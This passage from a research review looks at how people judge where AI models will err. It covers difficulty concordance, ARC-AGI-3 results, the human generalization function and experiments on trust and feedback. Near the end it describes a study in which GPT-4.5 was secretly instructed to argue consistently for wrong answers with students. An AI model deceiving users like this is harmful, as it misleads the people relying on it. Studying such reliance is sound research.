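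The economists argue that a bizarre misunderstanding is a bad sign in a person but a poor guide to Dewey's usefulness, since parents rated most of its answers as useful. There is another reason to think that people were reacting to the wrong mistakes. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will see that it is irrelevant, but she may not notice a more reasonable misunderstanding, which can therefore do real harm. One parent asked whether her baby, who had Covid, would be all right. Dewey answered with information about mothers who catch Covid during pregnancy, and described the risks to the baby as quite low. A worried parent reading quickly could take that as reassurance about her own child.

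In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), the economist Raux proposed that developers training chatbots might give extra weight to the mistakes that damage trust most, rather than only maximise the quality of answers. A chatbot trained like that would probably keep more of its users, but if its remaining mistakes all looked reasonable, users would also find them harder to catch.

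### An experiment in which easy mistakes mattered little

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected failures on easy tasks to put people off an AI tool more than failures on hard ones, partly because of work by Dreyfuss and Raux. They had 577 US adults watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes and a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were the simplest diagrams for some participants and the most complex for the others.

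Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who cares only about average winnings and thinks the tool has a 50% chance of success should bid 25 cents.

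The average bid fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made less difference. Participants bid 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a gap that was just over a cent before rounding and not statistically significant.

This result is compatible with the earlier work. In the ChatGPT experiment, the estimated difference in expected success between an easy failure and a hard one was about 5 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 cents with a 50-cent prize. Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and a true gap of 3 cents, as large as the effect of two extra errors, is within their margin of error. Their experiment is good evidence against a large aversion to easy mistakes, but it can't rule out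 one of the size that Dreyfuss and Raux found.

Some results also suggested an effect. Errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' ratings of how much AI helps them, on statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", more than errors on hard diagrams did. And participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. This second pattern comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but Raux had similarly predicted weaker effects among people familiar with AI. People who have often heard that chatbots can pass exams and miscount letters may no longer be surprised when AI fails at an easy task.

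Anthis and colleagues explain their result by two factors that affect how people react to an AI's uneven abilities. Alignment is how well the AI's pattern of successes and failures fits what the user expected. Clarity is how sure the user is about what the AI can and cannot do. A calculator is nothing like a person, since it excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet people know what it does and rely on it without hesitation. Good alignment makes clarity easier to achieve because the user needs fewer examples. Clarity can also come from long experience or from an obvious pattern.

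In the diagram experiment, the tool failed either on the simple diagrams or on the complex ones. Both patterns were obvious because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, with a summary of the results at the end. Errors on simple diagrams matched people's expectations less well than errors on complex ones, but were about equally clear. The bids were similar, as they should be if clarity matters most for use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats uneven reliability as an information problem, because a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if people cannot tell where it is weak.

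The participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers saw one result at most, so they had to infer the rest from what they knew about people. The delegation experiment fits this explanation too, because after 60 choices the average participant no longer expected Morgan to do worse on the hard problems.

The two studies also measured different things. In the part of the ChatGPT experiment on reactions to a result, participants gave a probability for one hard question. Anthis and colleagues averaged bids over eight new diagrams, two easy, four of medium difficulty and two hard. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones without changing her average. Participants also had to write the instructions for the new diagrams, so a low bid could reflect doubts about their own writing as well as about the tool.

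The researchers propose a follow-up in which the pattern of errors is harder to spot, for example because the errors depend on unusual characters in the diagram's labels or occur at random. They expect people to be more reluctant to use a tool if they can't see a pattern in its failures than if the failures are merely surprising. Everyday chatbot use is closer to the first situation, because people come across mistakes one at a time, in no particular order, and without a summary.

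## Whether AI errors follow human difficulty

The difficulty of school mathematics questions for people hardly predicted which ones ChatGPT 3.5 got wrong. But *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which tested 32 models on five kinds of task, found that errors became more common as questions got harder for people. The models still got some easy questions wrong.

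### From three-letter anagrams to 100-digit sums

The models date from 2020 to 2023. Ten were from OpenAI's GPT series, the latest being two versions of GPT-4. Ten were Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve were from BLOOM, an open scientific project. About half were raw models, trained only to continue a text. Developers had trained the rest further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

To measure difficulty, Zhou and colleagues asked people recruited online how likely a person was to fail various questions. For each kind of task, they then chose a measurable feature that tracked those expectations and converted it into the percentage of people expected to fail.

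| Task | Example | What makes it harder | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24427 and 7120 | More carrying | 35% |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "efe" | More letters | 18% |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 27 km of Toronto | A less well-known starting city | 92% |
| Science | Identify the missing reagents in a reaction | People's own ratings of the question | 100% |
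| Transforming text | Extract the domain from an email address | Longer text and more changes | 39% |

These percentages show what people expect, and users must rely on their expectations when deciding whether to check an answer. The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings and used software to classify about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

Accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose for almost every model and task, with BLOOM on addition the main exception. The school mathematics experiment may have found no such decline for ChatGPT because its questions covered a narrower range of difficulty than these sums, which ran from one digit to 100 digits. A user can be fairly sure that these models did worse on a 60-digit sum than on a two-digit one, but would have had much less reason to expect a difference between two homework problems.

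### Why easy questions were still risky

Users who check only a model's answers to hard questions need its answers to easy ones to be right. Zhou and colleagues use a score called difficulty concordance to measure how well a model meets this need. The score is highest when the model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. The more gradually its accuracy falls as questions get harder, the lower the score.

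A model whose success correlates more strongly with human difficulty can still make more errors on easy questions. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. When the questions are sorted into four equal groups from easiest to hardest, the first model's success rates are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the second's are 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%. Someone who checks only the harder half will miss 15 errors by the first model and none by the second. Yet the rank correlation between difficulty and success across the four groups is -1 for the first model and -0.89 for the second.

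The real models were more like the first one. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, and came close to a safe region only in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Models with the extra training were right more often than raw ones but had lower concordance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers were aiming for higher benchmark scores, which a model can achieve by solving more hard questions while still missing easy ones.

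"Easy" was relative, however. All three geography questions the paper prints as examples have an expected failure rate above 90%, and few users would be shocked if a chatbot missed one. The GPT models' failures on short anagrams are better evidence of mistakes that a person would find silly.

### Fewer refusals, and errors that people missed

Mistakes on easy questions would do less harm if models declined to answer whenever they were likely to be wrong. But abstention fell sharply between the first GPT-3 models and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model with extra training. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Wrong answers replaced many of the abstentions. Models also didn't abstain much more often as questions got harder.

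Part of this fall is less worrying than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues counted any output that didn't answer the question as avoidance, including irrelevant text. The early models often produced such text by accident, with no sign of detecting their own limits. Still, users can see that irrelevant text isn't an answer, whereas a plausible but wrong city name gives them no warning.

In a second study, people judged whether models' outputs were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers. This was rare only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. People could recognise the hardest questions as hard, but still often accepted wrong answers to them. The belief that AI fails on hard questions was therefore correct for these models, but it didn't make people careful enough. Most participants were not experts,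 who would presumably have caught more errors.

### What newer models change

The models were already old when the paper came out. Computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), pointed out that *Nature* received the manuscript in June 2023 and published it 15 months later. By then OpenAI had released o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Haya tried the paper's example prompts on a preview version of o1 and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. Another outside expert quoted there, Andreas Kaltenbrunner, objected that anagrams, sums and geography are particularly hard for language models and that few people use them for such tasks.

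In a supplement on newer models, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed that o1-preview could unscramble "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They found similar pairs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They picked these examples by hand, as Haya did his, so neither side shows how often newer models fail. Both could be right, since a model can improve a great deal and still miss an easy anagram.

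The closest follow-up, by an overlapping team, is *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models, including o1, on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and did not repeat the 2024 tests. GPT-4o rated each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Failures rose along an S-shaped curve as the rated demands increased.

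Models still make errors on easier problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems and 13.3% on a set of hard olympiad problems. A user would have ranked the two sets correctly, but would have missed errors in nearly one in ten of the easier answers by leaving them unchecked. Similarly, a model's ability score doesn't mark a level at which it is reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give Llama 3.1 405B an ability of 4.3 in natural science, which means that it has a 50% chance of success on questions at that level.

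The scales also show why a general sense that a question is "hard" can mislead. The DeepSeek model scored 59.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 61.8% on the easier olympiad problems. The science questions required less reasoning but more specialist knowledge, so someone who judged difficulty by the amount of reasoning required would have ranked the two sets in the wrong order.

### When experts judge the difficulty

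People who know a subject well can better estimate where AI will fail, even when they cannot answer the question themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models could predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The experiments came from studies published after March 2025, and the models had no web access, so they could not look up the results. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right 14% to 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human specialists.

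The specialists also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their own accuracy rose from about 5% on the least feasible questions to about 80% on the most feasible. The models were also more accurate on questions that the specialists considered more feasible or less difficult. The models' own ratings of the questions barely predicted their accuracy, which stayed near 20% at every rating. A scientist deciding whether to trust a model's prediction would therefore do better to ask a colleague how predictable the experiment is than to ask the model.

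Most users can't make such judgements. The specialists worked within their own subfields, and three-quarters of them had doctorates. The question format may also explain part of the match between their ratings and the models' success. Models generally did better on multiple-choice questions than on those asking for a number, and the specialists may have found multiple choice more feasible too.

Human difficulty can indicate which problems AI fails more often without indicating how often it fails them. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) compares students and AI on programming exam problems. AI generally failed more often on the problems that more students failed, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But on several of the harder problems, AI passed much more often than students did. A teacher could use the students' results to decide which AI solutions to check first, but would overestimate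 how many were wrong.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of AI grading of short answers, found that agreement among human graders did not reliably predict how well models would agree with them. Human graders disagree when an answer is ambiguous or the marking rules are vague, but models can also have trouble with children's spelling, which a teacher may hardly notice.

### Mistakes that people and models share

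If people and AI fail on the same questions, a user's sense of difficulty should help her predict where the AI will fail. But she may also make the same mistakes as the AI, which would make them hard for her to catch. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short two-choice problems about everyday situations. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people and models often answered that it gets warmer.

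People averaged 71%. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose errors best matched theirs, averaged 61%, and its results across problem categories had a 0.89 correlation with people's. Both did worse, for example, when reasoning about a painting to the north of someone than about a city to the north.

When Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group to redo some of the problems they had missed, people tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended their wrong answers. Someone who is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to think the question is hard, or to doubt a chatbot that gives the same answer.

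The strongest models made fewer of these mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and their results matched people's less closely because they often succeeded where people failed. Other studies seem to find the opposite, that larger or stronger models resemble people more. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested sentences that tempt readers into a wrong interpretation, and found that larger models ranked the sentences' difficulty more as people did. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared 38 models and found that a larger share of the stronger models' logical errors were ones that a theory of human reasoning predicts, though the correlation was only 0.36. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that, on a set of visual puzzles, weaker models' errors were easier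 to tell apart from people's.

These results can fit together. The last two studies looked at what kind of mistake a model makes, while Studdiford and Lupyan looked at which questions it gets wrong. A strong model might avoid most of the mistakes people make, while the few it still makes closely resemble human ones. Models might also become more like people as they approach human performance and less like people once they exceed it. In either case, a user's own difficulty with everyday reasoning would be a poorer guide to the errors of the best models than to those of weaker ones.

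### Puzzles that AI could not solve in March 2026

Human difficulty is most useful for ranking similar tasks by risk, especially when an expert does the ranking. It is least useful for tasks that people manage and AI does not, such as the simple puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The games come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The designers were looking for gaps between people and AI, so the score doesn't measure how common such gaps are in ordinary use.

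OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described how GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored poorly on the benchmark's games. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions.

By September the gap had almost closed, at least on one setup. In the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while an adapted version also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100% in November. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*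 (2026) notes that this score also depended on the adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Someone who concluded in March that AI could not handle these games was right, but by September that belief was out of date. Knowing the newer model's name would not have been enough to correct it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score to the software around the model, which a user may never see. Two people could use the same model through different products and form different but accurate beliefs about what it can do.

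## Inferring from one answer to the next

Most users never see a model's test results, so they guess from its answers to their own questions how it will do on the next one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x′*.

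People judge each other the same way. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the work, gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. You might expect her to be good at constructing sentences too, even if you have never asked her about it.

### How a better model can do worse

A benchmark fixes the questions in advance. Vafa and colleagues let them depend on what the user chooses to ask:

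human-deployed performance = Σₓ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

The term *t* is 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The term *h*(*x* | *f*) is question *x*'s share of the questions the user gives the model, so the sum is the share of those questions that the model answers correctly. Because *h* depends on *f*, a new model can change the mix of questions as well as the answers.

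In the paper's example, two models get all arithmetic right, and the weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose there are ten questions on each topic. A user who correctly trusts the weaker model only with arithmetic gets 10 right answers out of 10. Another user sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, trusts it with all of mathematics, and gets 20 out of 30. The stronger model is at least as good on every question, but its success rate in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

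The second user has ten more right answers than the first user, and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her, she would have been better off with the weaker model.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model gets right everything that another does, as long as the better model misses at least one question and the weaker one gets at least one right. Their proof uses a hypothetical user who asks the better model only a question it misses and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Nobody behaves like that, so the proof shows that a benchmark can't guarantee which model will do better in use, but it doesn't show that reversals are common.

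The ranking can also reverse without any user being mistaken. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes an example in which 100 people ask each of two models for a routine email, and both models write a usable draft 90% of the time. The better model's drafts are usually excellent, which encourages people to come back with a difficult request, such as an email raising concerns about their team's direction. People who get a usable but generic draft ask for another routine email, and people who get an unusable one stop.

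In the second round, the better model therefore receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the other receives 10 difficult and 80 routine. The better model succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the other on 30%. Averaged over both rounds, the better model's success rate is 81.1% and the other's is 86.65%.

Li's method splits the second-round gap into two parts. On the mix of requests that the weaker model received, the better model would have scored 4.4 percentage points higher than the weaker one. The harder mix that it received lowered its score by 15.6 points, which left it about 11 points behind. Li also proves that the ranking can't flip if the better model's lead on the same questions is at least the shift in the mix of questions multiplied by the difference between the model's success rates on its best and worst kinds of question. Here that product is 7/9 × 20 = 15.6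 points, far more than the lead of 4.4.

But the better model also wrote 56 usable difficult emails, while the other wrote 3. Its success rate was lower because people rightly trusted it with harder work, whereas the lower rate in the calculus example came from misplaced trust. A company that tracks only the overall success rate can't tell these two situations apart.

Users can also affect the performance gap between two models even when they don't choose the questions. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone. The gap shrank to 5 points when people first tried the questions themselves and then used the models for help.

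### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to measure the human generalization function. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey didn't name any model.

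The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks. Of these tasks, 57 were from MMLU, a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law and physics, and 22 were from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks designed to be difficult for language models.

In a pilot with random pairs, most people didn't change their estimates. That is sensible, since knowing about a TV sitcom has little to do with being able to add. But a random sample would contain few inferences to study, so the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a model to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used mostly those pairs in the next.

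This produced 18,480 responses. For a final test, the researchers collected at least eight responses to each of 492 further pairs and counted the majority view on each pair as one example, bringing the total to 18,972. These examples show what people infer when they see a connection between two questions, but overstate how often people see one.

Some respondents explained their reasoning. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". Another lost confidence because the AI had trouble with an easy question, as Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model predicts. A third thought the AI had a database of questions that somebody had already answered, a theory that many people also gave in surveys about how chatbots work.

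### Training a model to predict belief changes

The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a person would change her estimate. BERT's input was the text of both questions and whether the model being judged had answered the first one correctly.

BERT's predictions had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.81. This means that when a pair of questions that changed people's beliefs was compared with a pair that didn't, BERT gave the first pair a higher probability of change 81% of the time. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether the questions came from the same task scored 0.69. People's inferences therefore depend on what the questions are about, in a way regular enough for a program to learn. GPT-4, given ten examples, scored only 0.64.

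BERT would probably score below 0.81 on ordinary pairs, because the test used extreme cases, which are easier to tell apart. About two-thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that the researchers' model had rated most likely to change a belief, and the rest came from the 1% it had rated least likely.

On 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted a belief change 46% of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that people who saw a model fail a chemistry question would probably revise their view of its chances on a metabolism question. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic color question would hardly affect people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer might. Both averages are probably too high because the training data contained so many pairs chosen to change beliefs, but the survey responses showed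 the same difference between right and wrong answers.

Participants in the school mathematics experiment reacted more to an impressive success than to a silly mistake. This could be compatible with wrong answers changing beliefs more often, because the experiment measured how far people's estimates moved, whereas BERT predicted only whether they would move at all.

### GPT-4 goes from first place to last

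Vafa and colleagues next asked how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight real models. Their score for each answer is:

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right. The score is her confidence, *b*, when the answer is right, and her doubt, 1 − *b*, multiplied by *α* when it is wrong. The researchers add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total, so the result is between 0 and 1.

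The number *α* represents how bad it is to rely on a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one is worth −*α*, she should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*(1 − *b*), or equivalently *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% when *α* is 1. Someone asking about a drug dose might set *α* to 99, which raises the threshold to 99%.

The researchers took the models' answers to 500 random pairs of questions and used BERT to simulate what people would believe. The table shows five of the eight models.

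| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but the worst at 99%. Alpaca came first at 99%, despite being the worst at 50%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A second scoring method, cross-entropy, produced a similar reversal, although GPT-4 was still the best at 95%.

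The paper also gives examples of survey respondents whose expectations were wrong. After seeing a model correctly answer an economics question that required a calculation, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong. It also worked out which position a soccer player ended up in after some swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

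### Why the reversal is weak evidence

At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. Alpaca scored 0.392 and GPT-4 scored 0.379, which means that simulated users were only a percentage point or two more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers than in Alpaca's. The paper's table gives no margins of error, and if GPT-4 got 80% of the questions right, its score depends mainly on about 100 wrong answers.

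A more accurate model can also come last at 99% simply because it is more accurate. Suppose two models make mistakes at random, one on 20% of questions and the other on 60%. People give a model's next answer a 64% chance of being right after seeing it answer correctly, and a 59% chance after seeing it answer incorrectly. The better model's first answer is right more often, so people are slightly more confident in its next answer, even when that answer is wrong.

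| | Model that is right 80% of the time | Model that is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in the next answer | 63% | 61% |
| Score at the 50% threshold | 0.578 | 0.478 |
| Score at the 99% threshold | 0.380 | 0.391 |

These two invented models score almost the same as GPT-4 and Alpaca, with the same reversal, even though neither invented model has a pattern of mistakes that could mislead people. The published scores therefore can't show that GPT-4's mistakes are in especially unexpected places.

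The score also does not reflect how many mistakes a model makes. Suppose each model gives 100 answers, and people accept 63 of the better model's and 61 of the other's, regardless of whether they are right. They would accept about 13 wrong answers from the better model and 37 from the other. Human-deployed performance, the measure the paper begins with, would be 80% for the better model and 40% for the other, so a cautious user would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

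The simulation also leaves out much of what real users know. Real users usually know which model they are using, but the simulated users started with the same expectations of GPT-4 and Alpaca. The simulated users also saw only one answer, while real users can learn from many. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they studied people as a group, that individuals may draw different inferences, and that those inferences may change as people gain experience with AI.

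All eight models are now far behind the best ones. A current model would get most of these questions right, so a user would learn even less from one right answer about where its remaining mistakes are. The survey's findings about how people draw inferences are more likely to last than the ranking of the models.

### Whether one answer predicts another

A smaller experiment in the same paper used high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles to test more directly whether people's inferences are more accurate about people than about AI. The researchers told respondents that some answers came from people and others from AI systems, but not which were which. Respondents therefore couldn't apply different rules to people and machines, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the answers themselves.

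When the answers came from people, the more confident respondents were that the next answer would be right, the more often it was. This connection was less clear with AI answers. The experiment covered only two tasks and 585 pairs of questions, and the human answers came from just 15 people.

Ashesh Rambachan, one of the paper's authors, told MIT that people's inferences fail because language models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a right answer on a test designed for people is good evidence of understanding only if the test-taker misunderstands things in the ways people do. A model that misunderstands in other ways can pass the test without understanding the concept. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people badly misjudge how AI will do from one task to the next because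 current models lack some of the mental processes behind human performance.

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge should tend to fail all the questions that require it. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for such groups in the results of 24 models. Apart from some models being better overall, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and that depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali corrected for guessing, only a marginal pattern remained. This suggests that failing a chemistry question is some evidence of how good a model is overall but little evidence of what it knows about metabolism in particular. The result is for multiple-choice questions, and models may show clearer strengths and weaknesses in other kinds of work.

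People's abilities are not always consistent either. Both people and models did well on a version of Studdiford and Lupyan's soup problem in which the soup gets warmer, but often failed the nearly identical one in which it gets colder. Someone who saw only the first answer would be too confident about the second, whether it came from a person or a model.

People also predict what an AI will do from what they would do themselves. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked participants to make economic choices, such as how to share money or whether to take a risk, and to predict what an AI would choose on a person's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants' predictions also tended to match their own choices. A user who lets an AI agent make decisions for her may therefore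 assume that it shares her preferences when it doesn't.

### Carrying beliefs over to new tasks and other AI systems

Vafa and colleagues studied inferences from one question to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people also carry their beliefs about an AI from one kind of task to the next. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks in random order: grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task and saw the correct answer after every round.

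Participants started a task about three points more confident for every ten points of extra confidence they had at the end of the previous one. The assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task also predicted their starting confidence, but only through what they had come to believe about it.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because if some AI systems are better than others at most things, doing well on one task is a reason to expect better performance on the next. In this experiment, though, carrying over a good impression from the picture questions was bound to mislead people, because whichever task came next had a lower success rate.

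Some people even apply what they learn about one AI to others. Across four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found that people generalized more broadly from an AI's mistake than from a comparable mistake by a person, apparently because they see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. Someone who catches one chatbot inventing a court case may therefore trust a different chatbot she has never used less.

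## Whether feedback corrects beliefs about an AI

People use what they know about other people, other tasks and other chatbots to guess how an AI will do on a new question. Bad guesses would matter less if experience corrected them. Several experiments have tested whether it does by repeatedly telling people how the AI did.

### Estimating an AI's trivia score

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. Each set covered art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right and how many another test-taker had. The other test-taker was "an AI system" for half the participants and a person who had taken the quiz earlier for the rest. Accurate estimates of the other test-taker's score earned a bonus. Two-thirds of the participants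 learned both true scores after every set, and the rest never did.

Without feedback, participants rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, and another person 0.8 points above. The AI's higher rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since an AI might be that much better at trivia. For the groups with feedback, the researchers therefore matched the AI's performance to the person's. They took the five best and five worst people from a pilot study and, for each topic, found a language model with about the same score. A participant who learned perfectly from the feedback would have finished by giving the AI and the person the same rating.

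Most of the learning happened in the first four to six sets, and estimates changed slowly after that. At the end, participants still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person, and an inaccurate AI about 0.2 points above an equally inaccurate person. The gap without feedback was 2.2 points, so feedback seems to have removed most of it. The remaining gap was at most five percentage points, too little to change many decisions.

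Participants learned less about their own ability than about that of the test-taker they were paired with. Those paired with a weak one outscored it by about three points, yet after 16 rounds of results they still expected to do about as well as it did. People need to judge both abilities when deciding whether to hand a task to an AI, but feedback hardly improved participants' judgment of their own.

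People may also adjust too slowly. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every round. At the start of each task, they also asked participants what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The researchers used the replies to work out how firmly each person held their first estimate and how far Bayes' rule would move it. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would.

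Suppose an AI is right 30% of the time, but a user believes it is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it get eight of ten answers right. She then sees ten more answers, of which three are right. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to (8 + 3)/20 = 55%. If she lowers it only half as far, it will still be about 68%.

### One ability or four

To find out what participants believed about each topic, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, the family of examiners' models in which success depends on ability and difficulty. In its simplest form, only the difference between the two matters:

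chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*))

A test-taker with ability *a* = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty *d* = 0, or about nine right out of 12. On a question of difficulty 1, the chance is 50%, or six out of 12. Examiners work backwards from scores to abilities and difficulties. Kelly and colleagues did the same with the scores participants had estimated, to find the ability each participant attributed to the AI.

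A model in which participants gave the AI a separate ability for each topic predicted their last four estimates better than one in which they gave it a single ability for everything, so people did notice that the AI had stronger and weaker topics. But they expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's. Someone who thought the AI was good at art questions tended to think it was good at cities too. The true scores didn't justify treating the AI differently, because its strengths and weaknesses closely matched the person's.

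This expectation slowed participants' learning about the weak AI, which got 63% of the mathematics questions right but only 29% of the art questions. After the first round of results, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been too pessimistic. By the end, their estimates differed somewhat more between topics but were still too close to the AI's overall average.

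Participants had little evidence to learn from, since 16 sets meant only four results per topic. The "AI system" was also a composite of different models. The weak system used one version of the question-answering model UnifiedQA for art and cities, another version for video games, and GPT-3 for mathematics. A single model's abilities might be more closely correlated across topics than the composite's, which would make the participants' expectation less of a mistake. The experiment is better evidence about how people learn than about whether today's models have uneven knowledge.

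### Following an AI that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop acting on advice from an AI that keeps misleading them. In one of their four experiments, 203 psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The model had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four chats it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. About half of the students saw the correct answer after each chat.

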